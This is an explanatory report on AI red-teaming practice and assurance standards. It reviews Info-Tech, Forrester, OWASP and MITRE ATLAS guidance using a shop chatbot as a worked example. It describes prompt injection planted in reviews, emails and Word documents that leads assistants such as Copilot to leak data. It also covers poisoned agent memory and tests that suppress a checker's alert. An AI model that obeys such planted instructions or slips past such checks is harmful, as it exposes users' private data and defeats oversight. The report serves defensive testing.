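# How organisations set up AI red-teaming, and how it relates to assurance standards

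## What AI red-teaming is, and what an assurance standard is

AI red-teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. The red team plans and carries out the attacks, and the blue team defends the system. The target may be a language model, a chatbot that runs on one, or all the software, data and staff around it.

Red-teaming findings go first to whoever asked for them. Customers, insurers and regulators usually cannot repeat the attacks, so they want assurance, meaning evidence, gathered and judged by a stated method, that gives others justified confidence in a system. Other industries get this from published standards and from independent bodies that certify compliance with them. It is less clear whether this approach suits red-teaming, because good attackers improvise and a standard needs rules that everyone can follow.

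### From war games to language models

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. A lieutenant named von Reisswitz and his son developed the game, which used blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems as an intruder would.

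Language models came much later. Anthropic, an AI developer, described its early red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and released 38,961 recorded attacks. It tested models of three sizes and four types. Among those trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones. The other types showed no such trend. Collecting the attacks took eight months and 324 crowdworkers, paid $15 to $20 an hour, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

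Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has lost part of the original military practice. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly attack a finished model with prompts. A red team in the older sense would first ask whether the job needs AI at all.

### One chatbot and several ways to check it

For example, an online shop might have a chatbot on its help page. The shop rents the language model from the company that built it, called the developer. The shop is called the deployer because it puts the system to use with customers. The chatbot reads the returns policy, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to £50.

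A red team would try to get a refund for goods nobody bought, or another customer's address. It would also ask harmless questions and check for harmful answers, such as dangerous advice on mending a heater. Ofcom includes ordinary use among its red-team scenarios, and mentions the Google search feature that, without any attacker involved, told people eating rocks can be healthy.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find exploitable weaknesses. At the shop, the tester would attack the web server, the staff login and the order database, and might never send the chatbot a message. Penetration testing and AI red-teaming overlap, but the people doing them seem to have little contact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional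 papers noted an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the planning and scanning that normally begin a security engagement.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming and cyber red-teaming to merge, because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. Their opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own bug bounties and centres for reporting flaws. For the shop, at least, the case for merging looks stronger, because a thief seeking refunds could exploit a flaw in either the model or the payment software.

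A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers give to every model, usually with automatic scoring. In 2024 the industry group MLCommons released a trial version of one with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. The shop could use such scores to choose between two models. But none of those prompts concerns its refund rules, and testers using a fixed list cannot follow up a prompt that nearly works, which is most of what a skilled red teamer does. Because red teamers adapt their prompts as they go, two red-team exercises are hard to compare.

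An audit examines records and procedures against stated criteria, and the auditor does not have to attack anything. The auditor asks who approved the £50 limit, whether anyone attacked the chatbot before launch, and what the shop did about the findings.

Monitoring starts once the chatbot is live. Customers report bad answers, and staff read a random sample of replies. This catches problems that real customers run into, but only after they have happened.

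*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places AI red-teaming within the wider field of testing and evaluation, and gives its main aim as coverage, meaning a view of everything in a system that could do harm. This is a difficult aim for a chatbot that accepts any sentence in any language, because testers have no complete list of inputs to check.

### Why a deployer has something of its own to test

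The shop's chatbot finds the returns policy through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for each question. When a customer asks about a late parcel, software searches the shop's files and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input, alongside the question and the shop's standing instructions. The model then writes a reply using all three.

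All of this reaches the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. This allows prompt injection, which is text that an AI system reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. An attacker can type it into the chat or leave it in a product review for the system to fetch later.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. A researcher showed that instructions hidden in a Word document could make Copilot change a report without drawing attention to it. Copilot also carried the hidden text over into the new report, so the attack could spread from one document to another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that Microsoft's two fixes did not close the underlying flaw.

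Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the rule of thumb that trouble is likely in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The shop's chatbot has order records, reads product reviews and can put links in its replies, so it meets all three conditions. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly, but not with the shop's reviews or refund tool.

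Ofcom found that companies which build applications on someone else's model often red-team them whatever the developer has already done. It thought this especially important where the developer does not share its full results. Red-teaming the application is also useful because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination. Conversely, a system can be secure despite containing insecure parts, if the controls around them are right. This helps deployers, because many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. If ordinary software enforces the £50 limit, the limit holds however badly the model behaves.

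### Guidance, standards and certificates

Guidance is advice, so an organisation can follow only part of it without failing to comply. A standard is a document agreed by a recognised body, and if it contains requirements, an organisation can claim conformity with it.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, from which no deviation is permitted, and "should" marks a recommendation (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). If a standard reads "the deployer shall attack the chatbot before release and record the results", an outsider can check whether the deployer did so, and the deployer can fail. If it reads "the deployer should consider adversarial testing", a deployer that considers testing and decides against it has not breached the standard. Even a "shall" binds only organisations that claim conformity, unless a law or contract obliges them to comply.

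Testing, certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. Testing determines the characteristics of a thing. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a blood test. Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester or certifier is competent to do a defined kind of work. So a laboratory might test the chatbot, a certifier might certify the shop, and an accreditation body would assess the laboratory or the certifier, but not the chatbot.

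ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and one without accreditation may still be reputable, but its customers have no independent confirmation that it is competent.

How informative a certificate is depends on the requirements behind it. Many well-known certificates are for management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, which cover how an organisation governs an activity, not how well a particular product performs. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by the International Accreditation Forum and ISO, warns that certification does not mean the product itself meets any standard.

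On 25 March 2025, Microsoft announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, by Mastermind, an accredited certifier (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). In January, a research group called Aim Labs had reported a flaw in Copilot to Microsoft. An attacker could feed Copilot instructions that made it collect private data and send it out inside a link, with no action by the victim. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft fixed it in May (Field Effect, 2025, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). For some weeks, Copilot was therefore certified while still open to a critical attack that Microsoft knew about. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

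The next audit, like the first, found no non-conformities, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. On 3 December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three more ways to make Copilot leak confidential data, each starting with an email that the victim need not open. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no customers affected.

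None of this shows that the auditors were careless. They assessed areas such as governance, risk assessment and human oversight, and ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". When outsiders report flaws and the company patches them before anyone is harmed, that is some sign of decent management, though the Word document attack still worked after 144 days, which is a sign of poor management. A customer cannot learn from the certificate whether an email can make Copilot leak files, because finding out requires a test with such an email.

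### Five questions for any red-teaming arrangement

The scope of a red-teaming exercise defines whether the target is the model, the application or the whole system, which harms and attackers the exercise covers, and how long it lasts. The scope is based on a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they could damage. The shop's threat model might include a customer who wants free goods and a rival who posts reviews, but leave out foreign intelligence services.

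Staff, a hired firm, subject experts or the public may do the red-teaming. Snap, the social media company, paid outside hackers for each flaw they found in its AI features. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many of these hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

Ofcom describes four steps in red-teaming: set up the team and its objectives, attack, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip the last step because they are eager to launch. Testers should also have rules of engagement before the attacks start. This written agreement covers what they may do, when they must stop and whom they tell. At the shop, it would settle whether testers may trigger real refunds and what they do if a real customer's address comes up.

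The usual measure of red-teaming results is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, as judged by a stated criterion. A low rate can mislead because an attacker can try many times. If one attempt in a hundred extracts an address, and attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The rate also varies from session to session, so Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, advise repeated runs. They also say that attacks must suit the application, so a banking chatbot needs prompts about banking.

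The measured success rate of an attack also depends on who or what judges the replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical model outputs to eight automated evaluators taken from published research. On the same 520 replies from one model, Llama-3, one evaluator put the success rate at 1.9%, another at 7.7%, and a human annotator at 5.0%. The evaluator with the highest figure had counted dozens of replies as successes that the human had not, and most of these were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons. The two evaluators also gave conflicting results on whether Llama-3 was safer than its predecessor, while the human labels showed little difference. The models were small and old, and the human labels came from a single author, so the exact percentages matter little. But the spread between judges is worrying, especially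 since 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed gave no definition of harm.

When a red team finds nothing, the system may be sound or the team may have tested it badly, and the report can look the same either way. Ofcom complained in 2024 that without industry standards, evaluators could not easily know what good work looks like. Other fields usually address this by accrediting testers, but an accreditation body needs an agreed account of the work before it can judge who is competent to do it.

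## Advisory firms: the plans of Info-Tech and Forrester

A manager who has never arranged a red-team exercise may well start with an advisory firm, which sells research and consultations to other companies. One of the simplest plans comes from Info-Tech Research Group's *Get Started With AI Red-Teaming*, a slide deck by the analyst Ahmad Jowhar. The plan has four steps: define the scope, develop a framework, select technology or a vendor, and establish metrics. The firm announced it in an April 2025 press release, *AI Red-Teaming* (Al-Hassan, 2025).

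All four steps are preparation. Unlike Ofcom's four steps, they do not include the attack itself or fixing the problems it finds. Still, beginners are most likely to get stuck on preparation. With this deck, a manager would know what to decide and whom to invite, and could hold a useful first meeting.

### Scope

Info-Tech tells companies to set the goal of the exercise early and to state which systems they will test and how. It lists deciding which systems to test first as a common obstacle, but gives no method for ranking them. For example, a shop with a chatbot that issues refunds and an office tool that summarises meetings must work out for itself that it should test the chatbot first.

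The deck also lists eight attacks, which Info-Tech calls a threat model. They include prompt injection, theft of the model file, and "sponge attacks", which slow a system down with inputs that are hard to process. The list leaves out who the attackers are and what they want. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a short article from a larger advisory firm, gives better advice on threat models. It says the threat model must fit the application, because a chatbot and a drug discovery engine have different risks even if both use generative AI.

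Some entries on the list would mislead a beginner. Info-Tech describes prompt injection as cleverly written prompts, and recommends an acceptable use policy and user monitoring as defences. These do little against a rival who hides instructions in a product review, since the rival never has to open the chat. For models that carry malicious code, such as ransomware, the deck repeats its comments on image-recognition attacks word for word, including the claim that they are rarely a significant risk for generative AI. This looks like a copying error, but a manager who believed the claim might download a model without checking the file.

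### People and frameworks

The second step is to find the right people and process. Info-Tech asks for experts in AI, compliance, cybersecurity, data and ethics. At the shop, the data expert would know which customer records the chatbot can read, and the compliance expert what the shop must do if an address leaks. Majumdar and colleagues would also involve management, legal and risk staff, who can raise problems likely to appear after launch. Info-Tech's list lacks someone from the refunds desk, who would know how customers already cheat.

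Info-Tech does not say how many people a company needs, for how long, or who may stop a launch. Ofcom estimated the work for a fictional first exercise, in which a social media service tests a chatbot for a single harm, eating disorder content. The exercise would take 143 person-days, shared among 12 people: one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists. Running the attacks would take 55 of those days, and planning, analysis and the report would take the other 88, so a company that budgets only for the attacks will run out of money before it has a report. Ofcom expects repeat exercises to cost less.

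On process, Info-Tech mostly refers the reader to four frameworks: the guidance from Microsoft's in-house red team, MITRE ATLAS, the playbook of the US standards institute NIST, and a red-teaming guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. It compares them on five broad capabilities, such as whether they offer insight into "evaluating and testing AI models", and suggests that a company choose one based on its scope. But the four do different jobs, so a company could take its attacks from ATLAS, organise the tests with OWASP's guide and manage the resulting risks with NIST's playbook.

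Info-Tech also calls them "industry standards", but a company cannot claim conformity with any of them, so a supplier that advertises "alignment" with one promises its customers very little.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public knowledge base of attackers' methods, drawn from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023). MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. One ATLAS case study covers an attack on a facial recognition system used by a tax authority, with losses of over $77 million.

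The catalogue is a matrix of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of the attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, the tactic ATLAS calls initial access is getting into the system, and prompt injection is one technique for it. Info-Tech appears to have swapped the two column headings in its table of examples. In the same table, its description of data poisoning is instead about training models to write code.

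Suppose someone plants instructions in a product review, and the shop's chatbot obeys them, collects order records and sends them out in a link. The team can place each stage of the attack in the matrix and look for the one that is easiest to block. The shop might strip links from the chatbot's replies, which would block that route even if the injection still worked. MITRE (2026) did this kind of analysis for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identified the techniques that were chokepoints attackers rely on.

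ATLAS is growing quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 84 by that November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a move to monthly releases and much more material on AI agents. Info-Tech took its examples from the 2024 version, so a company should consult the current version of ATLAS.

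A small company faced with a long list of techniques has no obvious place to start. MITRE now helps a little by grading techniques on the evidence behind them. "Feasible", for instance, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grade does not measure how likely anyone is to try the technique on a particular company.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), recommends the ATLAS catalogue as a shared vocabulary because teams without one often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Testing against ATLAS can also become a checkbox exercise. The software company Netguru, in its *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, lists an automated "MITRE ATLAS" test of 9,660 probes that takes about two hours, but no batch of prompts can cover the whole catalogue, because it includes techniques such as tricking people into running malicious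 code.

### In-house or outsourced, and at what price

The third step is to choose tools and decide who will use them. Info-Tech describes the choice between a company's own staff and a hired firm roughly as follows.

| | In-house | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Exercises tailored to the company and its legal duties | Less customisation and control |
| Cost | Large investment in people and technology | Cost-effective for short projects |
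| Skills | Hard to find, keep and expand | Experienced testers, easy to scale up |
| Confidentiality | Lower risk of leaks | Higher risk of leaks |
| Effect on staff | Full control, quicker response to findings | Staff stay on their usual work |

The table is sensible but omits independence, which matters most when people outside the company will rely on the result. Staff who built the chatbot may be reluctant to report flaws that embarrass them. A hired firm has less reason to hold back, though it wants to be hired again.

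A company can also combine employees and outside testers, as in Ofcom's fictional exercise, where employees work with an outside expert on eating disorders. Ofcom thinks outsiders help most when the harm is specialised or high-risk, when a company lacks the skills, or when it wants the public to take part. It would make sense for the shop to hire testers for the first exercise and have an employee work with them, so that the employee could repeat the attacks after each update.

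Info-Tech's examples of tools and vendors are less helpful. PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool for finding risks in generative AI, would suit the chatbot. IBM's AI Fairness 360 detects and reduces bias in machine-learning models, which is a different task from stopping refund fraud. The entry for Amazon's cloud business describes tests on Amazon's own models rather than a product for sale.

Forrester tells companies to expect to pay between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for a "full stack" assessment, which also covers the infrastructure, the connections between programs and the pipeline that builds and releases the software. The price depends on scope, scale and methodology, but Forrester does not say how much each contributes.

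Computing is a small part of the price. Netguru estimates that model usage for its largest automated run, of 24,780 probes, costs about $1,239, assuming 5,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) per probe and $10 per million tokens. That is 5% of Forrester's lowest price. The rest presumably pays for software, skilled people and profit, so a buyer should ask how many hours of skilled work the quote includes.

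Forrester's range is at least plausible compared with the few other figures available. Ofcom reports that OpenAI had 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 for their time alone. Ofcom's own 143 person-days would cost $71,500 at an assumed $500 a day. In 2024, Ofcom found no firm that had published the full cost of a red-teaming exercise.

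Forrester's advice is "Don't cheap out". It argues that attackers still go after infrastructure, which companies often leave untested because of the cost. Sinha and colleagues made much the same case for testing AI and ordinary software together. But how much the shop should spend depends on what it could lose. At £50 a refund, a thief would need thousands of refunds to cost the shop as much as a $200,000 assessment, and ordinary software can limit refunds far more cheaply. A leak of the whole order database would be much worse, so access to that database is the better place to spend money. Forrester also suggests a cheaper way to start, which is to attack a prototype and use whatever breaks to justify a bigger budget.

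### Metrics that can fall for the wrong reason

In the fourth step, Info-Tech suggests three metrics: the frequency and severity of the vulnerabilities testers find, the number of successful attacks, and compliance with regulations. Info-Tech says successful attacks should decrease once the company has put safeguards in place.

They can also fall because the testing got worse. Suppose a red team attacks the shop's chatbot 200 times in January, 100 times by typing in the chat and 100 times by planting instructions in reviews. Typed attacks work 4% of the time and planted ones 16%. Here are three results the team might report in April.

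| Test | Typed attempts | Planted attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | 20 | 10% |
| April: same chatbot, half the attempts | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10% |
| April: same chatbot, fewer planted attacks | 175 | 25 | 11 | 5.5% |
| April: a real fix that halves both risks | 100 | 100 | 10 | 5% |

All three Aprils look like successes by Info-Tech's measure. We can detect the problem with the first, where the team did less, from the attack success rate. But that rate doesn't reveal the problem with the second, where it nearly halved with no change to the chatbot because the team switched to an attack that was easier to block.

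Researchers make a similar mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft staff, examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study gave its own method 392 tries at each harmful request but scored only one reply per request for the rival, so the two rates measure different things.

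Chouldechova and colleagues then put undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its replies vary more. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 elaborate attack methods had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is not exact, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated tries. The shop could make the reverse mistake and take the effect of fewer tries for a safer system. If each try has a 10% chance, ten tries per goal give a 65% success rate (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a team that cuts back to one try will report 10%.

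Judges cause trouble too, as the eight automated evaluators in the study by Wan and colleagues showed. If *a* is the true success rate, the average rate that a judge reports is:

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches × *a*) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet on average it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes on the first system, while the corresponding figures for the second are 76% and 16%. A chatbot could appear to improve in the same way after an update that changed only the style of its replies.

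The shop can fix this at little cost. It should keep a fixed set of attacks, repeat it after every change with the same number of tries and the same judge, check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, and compare only those results over time. It also needs fresh attacks, because developers can fix only the known ones, but it should count these separately. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming is meant to prove that a flaw exists, not to measure anything. A flaw that leaks one address in 5,000 attempts is worth fixing regardless of its effect on the rate.

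The number of vulnerabilities is a poor target for a similar reason. Better testers find more of them, so a manager whose bonus depends on a falling count has a reason to hire less skilled testers. The count also depends on the size of the test. In a warning about the cyber risks of new models, the UK's AI Security Institute said that readers should interpret test results in light of the tests' computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

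Forrester handles this better than Info-Tech. Like Srivastava and colleagues, it recommends repeated runs, and it tells companies to report risk as a probability. However, that probability applies only to the prompts the testers chose, so it does not measure how often real thieves will succeed against the shop.

The usefulness of the third measure, compliance, depends on the quality of the list of laws behind it. Info-Tech summarises the position in the United States, Canada, the EU, the UK and Australia, and most of what it lists is advice. The American "AI Bill of Rights" was a non-binding White House document from 2022. The British and Australian entries are guidance from cybersecurity agencies. Info-Tech describes a comprehensive Canadian law as in progress, but the bill had lapsed in January 2025, before the press release came out.

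The EU AI Act is the only source of binding duties mentioned. Info-Tech wrote that the act "will require" red-teaming of general-purpose models, but the rules for those models began to apply in August 2025, and only developers of the most powerful ones must do adversarial testing. A shop would not take on that duty by using a rented model for a chatbot on its help page.

### What the firms are selling

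Info-Tech opens its case with alarming figures, including that 85% of security leaders do not believe traditional solutions can defend against AI-based threats. The source is Darktrace, which sells security software. The figures also concern attackers who use AI, whereas red-teaming tests an AI system against attacks on it. Adversa AI, another security vendor, repeats the 85% figure in *Get Started With AI Red-Teaming*, a blog post reviewing Info-Tech's deck.

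Info-Tech sells advice, and its deck offers calls with its analysts. Al-Hassan directs readers who need tools to SoftwareReviews, a platform that Info-Tech owns. Forrester's article also promotes a paid report and a conference session. Firms that sell such help are unlikely to tell a manager that a project is too small to need it. Still, the basic advice to define a scope, mix the team and test more than the prompts is sound and costs little to follow.

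Gartner, a competitor, publishes less on the subject for free. Its *AI Cybersecurity Leadership* (2026) lists five steps for security chiefs, and red-teaming is not one of them. In the public summary of their client report *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, Schmidt and Xu (2026) tell companies that sell AI products that robust automated red-teaming will earn trust. A deployer could reasonably ask its supplier for the red-teaming results.

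Vendors also use the advisory firms' paid reports as advertising. Enkrypt AI (2025), which sells automated red-teaming, announced its inclusion in Forrester's report as a mark of leadership. The security company Zscaler offers the report for download and points out that it mentions SPLX, a red-teaming firm now part of Zscaler. On the download page, Zscaler says the report helps readers replace human-led testing with automated methods. But according to Zscaler's blog post about the report, *Why AI Red Teaming Matters for Enterprise Security*, Forrester concludes that the most effective programmes combine the two.

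## OWASP's guide: testing the model, the application and the system around it

A company that has finished Info-Tech's four steps still has to decide what to attack. OWASP's red-teaming guide, one of the frameworks on Info-Tech's list, is mostly about that decision. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a community of security practitioners best known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks, including one for applications built on language models. The project behind the language-model list has over 30,000 members, according to OWASP (2026).

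The list named the risks but did not explain how to test for them. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, Sankar and Dunn (2024) proposed developing a common method and a standard set of evaluations to fill that gap. They called AI red-teaming "still a black art", with no standard tests and no agreed way to interpret the results. OWASP (2025) announced the guide the following January and asked readers to report what was missing.

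OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) outlines a red-teaming method. It lists many third-party tools and datasets rather than setting standard evaluations, so two companies that both follow it can still run quite different tests.

### Four places to look for faults

OWASP's guide divides AI red-teaming into model evaluation, implementation testing, system evaluation and run-time analysis. A company that leaves one out will miss faults that the other three are unlikely to find.

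Model evaluation tests the model in isolation, for problems such as bias, leaked training data and weak safety training. The guide cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models gave different job recommendations for input in Standard American English and African American English. A model with this bias might respond to some of the shop's customers as if they were dishonest because of how they write. Each reply could look reasonable on its own, and no filter or password would have failed. Testers would look for the bias by sending the same complaint many times in each of two dialects and comparing the replies.

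Implementation testing covers what the deployer adds to the model, including its standing instructions, its filters and the documents it can fetch. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker posts a product review containing a link to a harmful site. The chatbot copies the link into a summary, and a customer who trusts the shop clicks on it. This can happen even if the review contains no instructions for the AI. The model's developer could not have found this fault because it never had the shop's reviews, and a penetration tester looking through the database would see an ordinary review.

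System evaluation covers the surrounding software: servers, permissions, connections to other programs, and components from suppliers. OWASP mentions attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, made public at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than the model to reach sensitive data. Tests of the model would not catch this, because a model can answer accurately and politely from a file the user should not have been able to open.

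Run-time analysis covers what happens when people and other AI systems work with the chatbot. Suppose the shop sends refund requests above £50 to an employee, with the chatbot's recommendation. After a few weeks of good recommendations, the employee starts approving the requests without reading them. All the software works, so only a test that includes the employee will reveal the problem. For instance, testers could add a fraudulent request to the queue and see whether the employee approves it.

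The four parts overlap. Limits on how many requests a user may send, for example, appear in three of the four checklists. OWASP also wants testers to use what they learn in one part when testing the others, so they should take attacks that worked on the bare model and try them on the full application. For instance, if the model writes an image link that sends private data to an attacker's server, testers can check whether the application removes the link.

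The checklists have roughly 230 entries, most of them a few words long. One is "Testing for thermal/mechanical prompt attacks", with no explanation of what those are. OWASP admits that it lists techniques without full methods, and tells readers to choose what suits them. Its advice on where to start is more helpful. Info-Tech gave no method for ranking systems, but OWASP prioritises those that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and the shop's chatbot does all three.

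### Running the exercise

The ideal team in the guide has skills in AI engineering, adversarial machine learning, prompt writing, penetration testing, social science, risk assessment and technical writing. Few online shops employ people with all of these skills. The quick-start pages list only AI engineers, security experts and, if possible, someone from ethics or compliance. OWASP gives no headcount or budget, so Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days is a better indication of the amount of work.

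For the threat model, OWASP uses four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good enough job? OWASP also wants the threat model to cover the culture and laws of the places where people will use the system. In the guide's example, when testers asked a Japanese carmaker's chatbot in English about legal blood alcohol limits, it answered based on the laws of English-speaking countries, which is dangerous advice for a tourist driving in Japan.

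Some of the advice suits developers better than deployers. For example, OWASP tells testers to investigate the model's architecture, including its number of layers. The shop usually could not get these details for a rented model, and would not need them to stop refund fraud.

Before testing starts, legal, risk and security staff should agree on the metrics, the thresholds and who hears about serious findings. If the shop sets an acceptable leak rate only after seeing the results, a manager who wants to launch will be tempted to accept whatever rate the chatbot achieved.

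OWASP's guide has little guidance on thresholds, though OWASP promises more in future. As an illustration, it suggests flagging a prompt as a possible vulnerability if it succeeds after 15 attempts. Fifteen attempts are too few to find rare failures reliably. If an attack works once in a hundred tries on average, and the tries are independent, 15 tries have only about a 14% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99¹⁵). A 95% chance would require 299 tries.

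Some of the suggested metrics count activity, such as the number of tests completed each week, and a team can raise that number without finding anything. The detection rate, which is the share of attacks that the company's defences detect, is more useful. OWASP treats an attack that sets off no alert as an important finding. At the shop, measuring this rate would show whether anyone would notice a thief who tried 5,000 prompts in one night.

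The guide also has a chapter on mature red-teaming, but it gives no scale for companies to grade themselves. OWASP describes a mature team as one that works closely with risk, legal and incident-response staff, has written rules of engagement, and sorts its findings into four levels of severity. OWASP thinks the most important test of maturity may be whether serious findings reach senior management quickly. A company could check this by reporting a staged critical flaw and timing the response. OWASP also warns that AI red-teaming has limited value for an organisation that has not yet learned to build ordinary software securely.

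### The argument over models and systems

Six months after the guide came out, Majumdar and colleagues argued that AI red-teaming still concentrated on flaws in models and neglected the systems and people around them. They added that most testing was in English, and that most employees who did red-teaming had limited knowledge of fields such as linguistics, law and ethics.

They propose red-teaming at two levels. At the micro level, testers attack the model. At the macro level, they examine the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the shop's managers would write down what the chatbot must never do before anyone chose a model. At retirement, someone would check what happens to stored chats that contain customers' addresses. Findings at each level should also guide work at the other. If testers find a new weakness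 in the model, the shop should reconsider the risks to the whole system. It should also use what it knows about its customers to decide which weaknesses testers look for first.

OWASP's guide had already addressed much of this criticism, at least on paper. Only about 70 of its roughly 230 checks concern the model in isolation, and it recommends starting tests early and continuing them after launch. But its life cycle begins with acquiring a model, after the point when a company should ask whether it needs one, and it barely mentions retiring the model.

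OWASP's escalation procedures also stop at the company's own senior management, and this gap matters more to deployers. The shop cannot repair a model it rents, and other businesses that rent the same model probably have the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues want centres that pass reports of flaws to everyone affected, much as software companies already share reports of security holes.

The criticism also concerns what red teams do, and a broad checklist does not prove that anyone works through it. The guide itself contains reasons to expect that many teams will not. OWASP notes that the available tools typically test standalone models or web interfaces, and model evaluation is the only part for which it lists the reports a team should deliver. A team short of time will probably run the tools it has and write the listed reports. A supplier could then say that it used OWASP's guide after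 testing little more than the model, so a customer should ask which of the guide's four parts the supplier covered.

Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their approach, so they do not show that it works better. They also concede that it needs organisational changes and new tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. Managers do not need a red team to ask whether the shop needs a chatbot, though the question is a good one. Stretching the term "red-teaming" to include it also makes reports harder to compare, because they then mix business strategy with attacks. OWASP's narrower scope seems the better basis for a contract with testers, provided that someone has already asked the larger question.

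### Tests for agents

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending emails or making payments, with little supervision. OWASP's guide names twelve kinds of test for agents but leaves the detail to a separate document, which became the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced it with another OWASP project, the AI Exchange.

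One of the twelve tests is called "checker out of the loop". The checker is the person or program that should be alerted to a dangerous action in time to stop it. Testers push the agent past a safety limit, suppress the alert, and see whether a fallback stops the agent. Another test covers the agent's memory. Suppose a customer tells the shop's chatbot that a manager has approved all future refunds on the account. If the chatbot stores this as a fact, it may act on it a week later, and a test confined to one conversation would not show the problem.

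Huang (2025) is a guide for experienced testers and leaves out threat modelling, the ranking of risks and plans for fixing them. A company that used this guide alone would end up with a list of weaknesses and no way to decide which to fix first.

*AI security testing*, on the OWASP AI Exchange's own site, gives more exact instructions. It recommends testing the controls on an agent's tools without going through the model. At the shop, testers would send a forged request for a £500 refund straight to the payment software. If the software pays it, the £50 limit exists only in the chatbot's instructions.

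The guide applies the same principle to RAG, advising testers to query the document search directly from different users' accounts. If the search returns a file the user is not allowed to see, the system has failed, even if the model does not use it. The guide also advises testers to delete a document and confirm that it has gone from the search index and any temporary copies. This addresses a small part of the retirement problem that Majumdar and colleagues raised.

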